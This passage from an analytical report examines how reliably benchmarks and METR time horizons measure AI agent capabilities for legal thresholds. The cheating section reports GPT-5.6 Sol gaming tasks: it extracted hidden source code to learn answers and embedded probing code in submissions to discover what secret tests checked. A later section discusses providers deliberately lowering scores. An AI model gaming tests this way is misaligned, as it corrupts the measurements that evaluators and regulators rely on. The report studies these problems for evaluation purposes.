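A benchmark can change even if nobody edits it, because many tasks download packages or use websites that change over time. Epoch AI points out that testers who build SWE-bench's containers from the same instructions on different dates may get different software.

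Buchanan and colleagues found this kind of drift in 12 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. On the eight tasks where drift was the only defect, the average pass rate fell by nearly 5 points after repairs. Much of that could be chance, but the drop on one task has a clear explanation. A broken build had left the checker without the correct answer, so it had been accepting wrong ones. Drift can therefore make a model look either weaker or stronger.

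Testers can prevent much of this by storing a finished copy of each container and numbering every version of the benchmark. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* requires new runs when the agent's environment changes, only regrading of the saved work when the grading changes, and neither when the documentation changes. A legal cut-off would also need to name the version, because Fable 5 with Claude Code scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on the harder version 3.0.

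### Telling faults from choices

A test condition is clearly faulty if it makes a known correct solution fail. Buchanan and colleagues applied this standard when they repaired the benchmark's limits, and generally allowed at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and the checker needed. Beyond that minimum, the right amount depends on what the test is meant to measure.

| Condition | Fault to remove | Choice to make and publish |
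|---|---|---|
| Memory and processor | Killing a container over a brief spike | Whether to reward economical methods |
| Time | Delays caused by a busy server | Whether speed counts |
| Tools and internet | Access to the benchmark's answers | Whether the agent may search and run code |
| Provider | Rejected requests, cut-off answers, wrong settings | Full or compressed model, with or without safeguards |
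| Software versions | Broken packages or missing files | Whether to use stored copies or the live web |

Testers also have to decide what to do with attempts spoiled by faults. Because of infrastructure errors, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of the original attempts from their analysis of failures. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure problems also meant that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

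Leaving out crashed attempts can raise a score unfairly. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of all its attempts and 5.8% crash. Leaving out the crashes raises the score to 63.7%, which is fair only if the agent would have solved the crashed tasks at the same rate as the others. Anthropic's experiment suggests that most would have failed anyway, because resource-heavy, unpromising approaches are more likely to crash. Repeating the crashed attempts on a machine with more spare capacity avoids having to guess how many would have succeeded.

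## How much does elicitation effort change the score?

A larger token budget can add less than one point or more than ten to an agent's score, depending on the benchmark. Letting the agent submit additional answers has added 6 to 17 points, and extra training has added 10 to 28 points for some small programming models. Testers who put in too little effort consistently get scores that are too low.

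### Why more runs do not fix weak elicitation

Averaging many runs reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for weak elicitation, which lowers the score on every run. Suppose an agent would solve 60% of the tasks with a generous token budget but solves only 50% on average with the budget the tester chose. Five runs might average 50.4%, and a hundred would probably come closer to 50%. The confidence interval would narrow around a score ten points below what the agent could achieve with the generous budget.

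A score shows what a model did with the methods the tester tried, and a better prompt or a larger budget might have raised it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, makes this point in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Some models do worse when they work for longer, so more elicitation effort does not always raise the score. A score can be too high if the agent cheats.

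### Prompts and token budgets

Testers can raise a score in five main ways, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive: tuning the prompt on practice tasks, allowing more tokens, allowing more attempts and picking the best, supplying better tools, and fine-tuning the model (training it further).

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes a checklist for these experiments. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures, keep test data out of the tuning, and report what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. The protocol cites older research in which elicitation improved results as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would have. That figure doesn't convert into benchmark points, and it predates today's models. There is little evidence on how much prompt tuning alone changes agents' scores. The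 planning prompt described earlier added about two points, which could be chance.

Token budgets are easier to study because a tester can record the score at every budget up to the limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this at AISI for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testing three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold and made ten attempts at each task. When an attempt's history grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model.

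An agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the scaffold reported after each submission whether the answer was right. In the other half, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The table gives the average gains in points.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from further submissions | Gain from splitting the tested budget over ten attempts |
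|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

These gains can't be added together because they overlap: further submissions also use tokens. The gains from larger budgets on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

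The gain from a larger token budget depends on the starting budget. Testers already allow millions of tokens on the two programming benchmarks, so allowing more adds little. But AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same benchmarks by about 25%. A legal test that allowed only 1 million tokens would miss most of that gain.

McFadyen and colleagues also give a way to judge whether a budget was large enough. It compares the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

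Remaining growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the researchers treat anything below 1 as levelling off. Say an agent scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 60.6% with 10 million. Dividing the 0.6-point gain by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2, because the tokens doubled) gives 2.0, so ten times as many tokens would add about two points if the trend continued. By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. All ten models that AISI had tested on 71 short hacking exercises were also still improving at 50 million.

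### What large budgets reveal in cyber tests

AISI first reported this pattern in March 2026, with the security firm Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the threshold were a 20% success rate, the model would reach it at about 14 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would place the model below the threshold, and one who stopped at 15 million would place it above.

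A single attempt at this scale is affordable. With the 50-million limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Repeating attempts across many tasks is expensive, though. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550, more than three times the $1,000 that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest as a guide for a benchmark in the EU's basket.

Irregular proposes choosing the token budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Cost per success is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A tester who is short of money could sensibly stop at the low point, but some attempts succeed only with a larger budget, and a test for dangerous abilities is meant to find those too.

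Newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones. On its cyber tasks, AISI measured the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend in time horizon across the past year's leading models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so testing with a small budget understates how fast models are improving.

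This is probably because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One AISI test is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

Larger token budgets may not help on every task. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and AISI notes that METR's results on some software tasks show less benefit from very large budgets. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

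### More attempts, better tools and extra training

Further submissions raised scores on all five of McFadyen and colleagues' main benchmarks, but the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the agent did not know which one. A user without an answer key would have to choose among the submissions. On HealthBench, agents often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

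On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the agent was told whether it was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Nobody could give such feedback on an expert question with no known answer. A programmer or a hacker, however, often gets it from the task itself, because the program runs or the attack works. Whether a test should provide feedback therefore depends on the real situation it represents.

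The last column of the table compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that share the same total token budget. The ten attempts count as a success if any one of them succeeds. Splitting the budget helped a lot on question-and-answer benchmarks and little on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. It also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A rule that fixed the number of attempts would favour some models over others, even if every model had the same number of tokens.

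Better tools belong here too. As the previous section described, they added 7 to 25 points for two Claude models on four benchmarks.

Fine-tuning is the most expensive elicitation method, and the measurements of its effect come from small models. Thangarajah and colleagues tested four programming models with the Claude Code scaffold, and each scored 10 to 28 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the general model it was fine-tuned from. The gain depends on the scaffold, since with OpenCode one of the four scored 10 points lower than its general version.

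These results don't show how much a tester could add to a frontier model, because its developer has usually trained it for agent work already. A law would also have to say how much extra training a tester can do and still be measuring the model that the provider released. A few hours might bring out an ability that the model already has, while a long course on similar tasks would teach it a new one.

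### How METR elicits and reviews

METR adjusts the set-up on practice tasks and then scores the model on separate ones. With six attempts at each task, this comes to about 1,000 attempts, which METR says could in theory finish in about a day. In practice, the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks or a task needs repair.

Besides checking the token budget, METR looks for cheating. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people review each one before METR decides how to score it.

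Thorough elicitation also depends on what the provider shares. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. An outside tester with an ordinary customer account would have had much less access. But the arrangement also gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the published account. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

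### How to count a cheated solution

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked.

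There are three ways to count such attempts, and they can give very different scores. In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at a task, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in three and failing in three.

- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%.
- If the tester discards the cheated attempts, it is 4 out of 7, or 57%.
- If cheating counts as success, it is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

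For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice changed the 50% time horizon by a factor of more than 20.

| Treatment of cheated attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

A legal cut-off at 40 hours would cover the model under two of the three rules. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

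Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because the agent might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding it is neutral only if agents cheat equally often on tasks they could and couldn't have solved. Discarding attempts also removed all of GPT-5.6 Sol's data on several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a capable model. For a legal test, METR's standard rule is the easiest to defend, provided that the tester also reports how often the agent cheated and the scores under the other rules.

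All three rules depend on detecting cheating, since a cheat that nobody notices counts as a success. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so a prompt written to maximize a model's performance could also change how many of its results are usable.

METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the state of the art.

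The problem may be easing. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. With fewer cheated attempts, the three rules would give more similar results. But METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

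### Maximum effort or standard effort?

According to AISI's protocol, testers looking for dangerous abilities have to test models at the upper limit of what they can do. If testers make less effort than a skilled criminal would, they may clear a model that the criminal can then misuse. The limit also rises after release because, as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford the budgets that only a well-funded laboratory uses today.

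The drawback of measuring a maximum is that testers cannot tell when they have reached it. Two competent teams could spend different amounts of time on the same model and report different results. A provider trying to work out whether a law applies to its model could not know how much effort was enough. AISI's protocol partly addresses this by matching the effort to a particular kind of attacker, with a given level of skill, expertise and computing power.

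Hobbhahn and colleagues, by contrast, only need to compare models with one another. For agentic tests, they ask for a set-up that every developer could reasonably be expected to use, that isn't tailored to one benchmark, and that is "not terribly underelicited". The set-up can be conservative but shouldn't fall far behind common practice.

This approach has an advantage because its cut-off is the score of a reference model. If a plain set-up lowers every model's score by ten points, the cut-off also falls by ten points, and the classification stays the same.

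As with scaffolds, the argument fails if a small token budget lowers some models' scores more than others'. Suppose the reference model scores 50% with a small token budget and 55% with a large one, while a newer model scores 48% and 65%. The newer model is two points below the cut-off with the small budget and ten points above it with the large one. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so this is a realistic worry, and it would affect the models that the EU's rule is meant to catch.

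A standard set-up with a generous budget would remove much of this risk. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets across a wide range, and their results suggest that on some benchmarks scores have nearly levelled off by the end of that range. That is probably good enough for the EU's question of which models match the most advanced ones, but it would not be enough for a rule about whether a model can do something dangerous at all. A score from a standard set-up can show that a model is above the threshold in such a rule, but not that it is safely below.

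### When the provider wants a low score

Developers usually want high scores because customers compare them, but a legal cut-off gives a provider whose model is close to it a reason to want a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways to get one. The provider could make the model itself worse, either overall or only on the benchmark that would lower the combined score the most, or it could leave the model unchanged and test it badly.

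They propose countering the first method by banning providers from training on the benchmark's test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. Statistical analysis or a whistleblower could expose a violation. The authority could also keep a hidden set of similar questions. A model trained to fail the public questions would probably do better on the hidden ones, and the gap would be a warning sign. This check would work less well if the provider had weakened the model on a whole subject, but that would also make the model worse for customers.

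Detailed instructions leave little room for bad testing with written questions. Agentic tests leave more room, so for those the proposal relies on the two safeguards described earlier: the provider's reputation and a repeat test by the authority.

The repeat test follows the provider's own stated methods, so it would catch a provider that misreported its methods but not one that openly chose weak ones. The proposal sets no minimum token budget for agentic tests. A provider could therefore choose a small budget, report it truthfully and pass the check, because the authority would use the same budget and get the same low score.

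## How precise is a time horizon?

METR's 50% time horizons for leading models are often uncertain by a factor of two or more in each direction. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest measured pace of progress, horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. The way METR analyses its data affects the growth rate much less than it affects individual estimates.

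### From task results to hours

METR calculates horizons from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks belong to about 80 families, each containing one to 20 similar tasks.

A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product. For times of one, two and four hours, it is two hours, which is less than the ordinary average of 2 hours 20 minutes because a slow attempt has less influence on it.

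Some tasks have no usable human times because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. An expert or a METR researcher estimates the length of these tasks instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks got their lengths this way.

METR then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as:

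Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

Tasks from large families count for less in this calculation because they partly repeat one another. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

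Rearranging the curve gives the horizon for any success rate p:

Horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 50%, the term in brackets is 1, so the 50% horizon is h. For p = 80%, it is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### What a shallow slope does

Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly one hour. Putting these values into the second formula gives (1/4)^(1/β) = 1/12, so β = ln 4 / ln 12, or about 0.56. With this slope, the curve gives the following predicted success rates.

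| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 46% |
| 48 hours | 32% |

Doubling the task length from 8 to 16 hours lowers the predicted success rate by only 10 points, so a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the time horizon. If the agent's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, its horizon would be about 17 hours. At 45%, it would be about 8 hours 20 minutes.

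The 50% and 80% horizons are calculated from the same two numbers, h and β, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) points out that improving on very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes shallower. Legal duties that apply above a certain 80% horizon could therefore stop applying to a model after it improved.

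The 50% horizon has a similar defect. In one test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The real agent had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by being shallower, which raised the predicted success rates on long tasks. Without the failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

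### How METR calculates the intervals

METR uses a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It draws task families at random from its list, so some appear twice and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It then fits the curve to the new sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval.

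*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking that estimate literally. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

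The intervals are this wide mainly because there are few long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the task set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None takes longer than 30 hours. For a rough estimate of the uncertainty, suppose that an agent attempts each of the 31 tasks once and solves about half. If the tasks are a random sample, the earlier formula for randomly chosen tasks gives a standard deviation of 9 percentage points for the success rate. That is almost as large as the difference between the predicted success rates at 8 and 16 hours.

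The fitted curve also uses results from the shorter tasks, which helps if the curve has the right shape. But a strong agent may succeed at many of the longest tasks. Cotra reports that, of the 19 software engineering tasks METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With few clear failures on the longest tasks, a much longer horizon fits the results almost as well as the estimate, which is why the upper limit is so much further from the estimate than the lower one.

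More attempts at the same tasks would do little to make a time horizon more precise, because repeating a task usually gives the same result. METR's public data for these 228 tasks already contain 24,008 runs, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all combinations of an AI and a task, every attempt had the same result, although the simplest model of the data predicted only about 60%.

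Adding new tasks makes the estimate more precise. METR's January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the interval fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Other ways to analyse the same results

The bootstrap accounts for the choice of tasks and chance in individual attempts, but it assumes that the shape of the curve and the human times are correct. In a March 2026 analysis, METR tested how much those assumptions matter, focusing mainly on Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon.

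| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting an error in the fit | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Using private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjusting for noisy human times | 36% lower for Opus 4.6, at 7 hours 38 minutes |

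METR has made the first change permanently. Until 3 March 2026, its software penalised steep curves, a common technique called regularisation. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models. METR corrected this without rerunning any tasks. A model with a corrected horizon of 12 hours could previously have had a published one of up to 15 hours.

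The alternative curves included several that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and some that assume no particular formula. METR compared them by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting an agent's results on it. A curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, almost a third shorter than the published one.

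A few tasks can change a model's time horizon by hours. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Counting only the private tasks changed most models' horizons by 5–10%, in either direction, but shortened Opus 4.6's by almost five hours. Nearly all of that drop came from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 solved four of them in at least 86% of its attempts, while Opus 4.5's success rate on them was between 0% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The most likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of work.

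Each change in the table leaves the horizon inside the published interval, and METR concluded that reasonable changes generally do. But changes can add up. When METR used only private tasks and also adjusted for noisy human times, it estimated Opus 4.6's horizon with four different curves and got results between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. Two of the four results are just below the interval's lower limit.

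### Errors in the human times

People take very different amounts of time on the same task. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Its researchers' own estimates are less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four. By the same calculation, the mean of four attempts would be within a factor of about 1.6 in 80% of cases, but most of the longest tasks had no timed attempts to average.

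These errors in task length make a strong model's 50% horizon too long, rather than cancelling out. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length somebody overestimated, so an agent that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did.

To estimate the size of the effect, METR added artificial noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extended the trend backwards to a point with no noise at all. This gave the 36% reduction for Opus 4.6. The method extrapolates beyond the data, and METR can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60% for frontier models.

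A different error shortens horizons instead. METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, although the people who failed would presumably have needed more time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens horizons by 28–47%.

The same post examined the uncertainty that comes from making few attempts per task and from using estimates for tasks where no human succeeded. Including this uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%, presumably because independent errors on many tasks partly cancel out. An error shared by all the tasks is more serious. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and the true value of a 12-hour horizon would be about 5 or 28 hours.

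METR's timed workers also had little background on the tasks. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and thinks a professional who did equivalent work every day would finish sooner. The unit is therefore an hour of work by a skilled outsider. A rule that referred only to "expert working time" would leave room for dispute about which expert it meant.

### Equal jumps in hours can mean different things

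METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They rated each task's difficulty based on which AIs solved it, and compared these ratings with the human times.

Tasks got harder fairly steadily as they got longer, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changed. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for this flat region gave better predictions for task families left out of the fit, and also moved some models' horizons outside METR's original 95% intervals.

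The affected models date from the GPT-4 era and had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves almost match the old ones once every model has the same slope. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear as researchers add longer tasks. If a legal cut-off fell in a flat stretch, a slight improvement could move a model from far below the cut-off to far above it.

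They also calculated an ability score for each AI without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the corrected horizons they had calculated. METR's chart may therefore work better as a scale of general ability on software tasks than as a literal measure of hours. That makes little difference when comparing models, but a cut-off of "8 hours" depends on the hours being literal.

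### Why the growth rate is steadier

The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. For example, if four successive models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and METR then finds that every task takes people twice as long as it had estimated, the horizons become 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Each is still twice the one before.

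An error that grows with task length would not cancel in this way. ErnestScribbler mentions one that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Recent models' horizons would then also be too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart suggests.

The growth rate is also statistically uncertain. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. Horizons would grow about tenfold in a year at the central estimate, about fiftyfold if the doubling time were 2.1 months, and about fivefold if it were 4.9 months. Extending the trend adds further uncertainty. Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) finds that four reasonable models fit METR's data equally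 well and give similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts.

Time horizons are still good at showing large differences between models. Nguyen and Fithian estimate GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. Opus 4.6's is 180 times as long by the published estimate, and 80 times as long even at the bottom of its interval. None of the corrections described above is nearly large enough to account for that difference. Horizons can also show that two models differ even when their intervals overlap. The intervals are wide partly because the set of tasks is limited, but every model attempts the same set, so an unusual one would tend to raise or lower all their horizons together.

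### The November 2026 update

METR's new task set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

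The longer tasks address the most obvious weakness of the old set, which had no tasks long enough to test a horizon of that length. Measuring how long tasks take people is still difficult, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on each one is expensive. The lengths of the new tasks are also partly estimates.

Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week therefore applies to work whose results a tester can check, and is weak evidence of how models perform on other work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

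Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR horizons from a separate index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the gap is larger than any of METR's statistical intervals, and fitting a better curve or running more attempts would not close it, because it comes largely from the difference between tidy test tasks and everyday research.

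### Converting the uncertainty into months

Because time horizons double at a roughly steady rate, the width of an interval in hours can also be expressed as months of progress. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its upper limit is 12.5 times its lower one. That is 3.64 doublings, or about 13 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

The lower limit is about four months behind the published estimate of 12 hours and the upper limit is about nine months ahead of it, a span of about 13 months. The doubling time is also uncertain. At the fastest and slowest rates in Kinniment and colleagues' interval, the span would be about 8 and 18 months, respectively.

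The table applies the same conversion to other models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a comment under shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) and are based on the older task set. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures count cheating as failure, which is METR's standard rule.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Progress covered by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 13 months |
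| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 13 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 11 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 10 months |

An error of a few months in either direction may be acceptable when tracking AI progress over several years. But a legal threshold has to be applied to one model at a time, and developers now release models much more often than once a year. Opus 4.6, for example, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

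### Testing cut-offs of 8 and 16 hours

A legislator might well set a time-horizon trigger at one working day (8 hours) or two (16 hours). Those cut-offs are one doubling apart, or 3.6 months of progress. The intervals in the table span about three doublings.

The 8-hour and 16-hour cut-offs both fall inside the intervals for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR's data don't show, at the 95% level, whether any of the three is above or below either cut-off. For Opus 4.5, this is partly due to the older task set. On the newer one, its estimate is about five hours, and an upper limit of 2.3 times that would be about 12 hours. That would put the model below the 16-hour cut-off, but not the 8-hour one.

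The lower limit of Mythos Preview's interval is half an hour above the 8-hour cut-off, but it is unclear whether the model is above 16 hours. GPT-6 Astra should be easier to classify. If its estimated time horizon of a working week means 40 hours, and the lower limit is proportionally as far below the estimate as it is for Opus 4.6, that limit would be about 18 hours, above both cut-offs. A time horizon can support a confident decision when a model is several doublings past a cut-off, which at the present pace means roughly a year after models first reach it.

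The intervals also leave out the choice of analysis, which can determine which side of a cut-off a model falls on when it is close. The published estimate puts Opus 4.6 above 8 hours, and the curve with a common slope puts it about 20 minutes above. Using only private tasks puts it below 8 hours, as do all four curves that METR adjusted for noise in the human times, with results between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. At the higher cut-off of 16 hours, the published estimate of 12 hours is too low to trigger a duty. If ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts applied in full to Opus 4.6, its horizon would be between about 15 and 18 hours, which could put it on either side of that cut-off.

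## How often would noise put a model on the wrong side of a cut-off?

On a 50-task benchmark, an agent whose average score is three points from a cut-off lands on the wrong side in about a quarter of single runs. Averaging ten runs lowers that to about 2%. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of the scaffold, the computing limits or the elicitation effort. If a rule doesn't specify those, it is unclear which side of the cut-off any model within roughly ten points of it belongs on.

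### The measured swings side by side

| What varies | Measured effect | Do more runs shrink it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, 500 tasks (Bjarnason and colleagues) | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points | Yes |
| Chance, about 30 tasks | Standard deviation often 2 to 6 points | Yes |
| Scaffold | Often up to 5 points, but 28.6 for Devstral-2 | No |
| Memory and processor limits (Anthropic) | 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | No |
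| Larger token budget (McFadyen and colleagues) | 0.3 to 12 points | No |
| Further submissions (McFadyen and colleagues) | 6 to 17 points | No |
| Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 (METR) | 95% interval from 2.3 times below the estimate to 5.5 times above it | Hardly, because it needs new tasks |

Random variation in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging four runs halves it compared with a single run. The scaffold, limits and elicitation rows show differences between averages, so more runs would measure them more precisely but not shrink them.

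The rule for counting successes can matter as much as anything in the table. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reanalysed public results from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. On the benchmark's telecom tasks, the model o4-mini scored from 42.1% to 98.9% depending on the run setting.

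### A worked designation on 50 tasks

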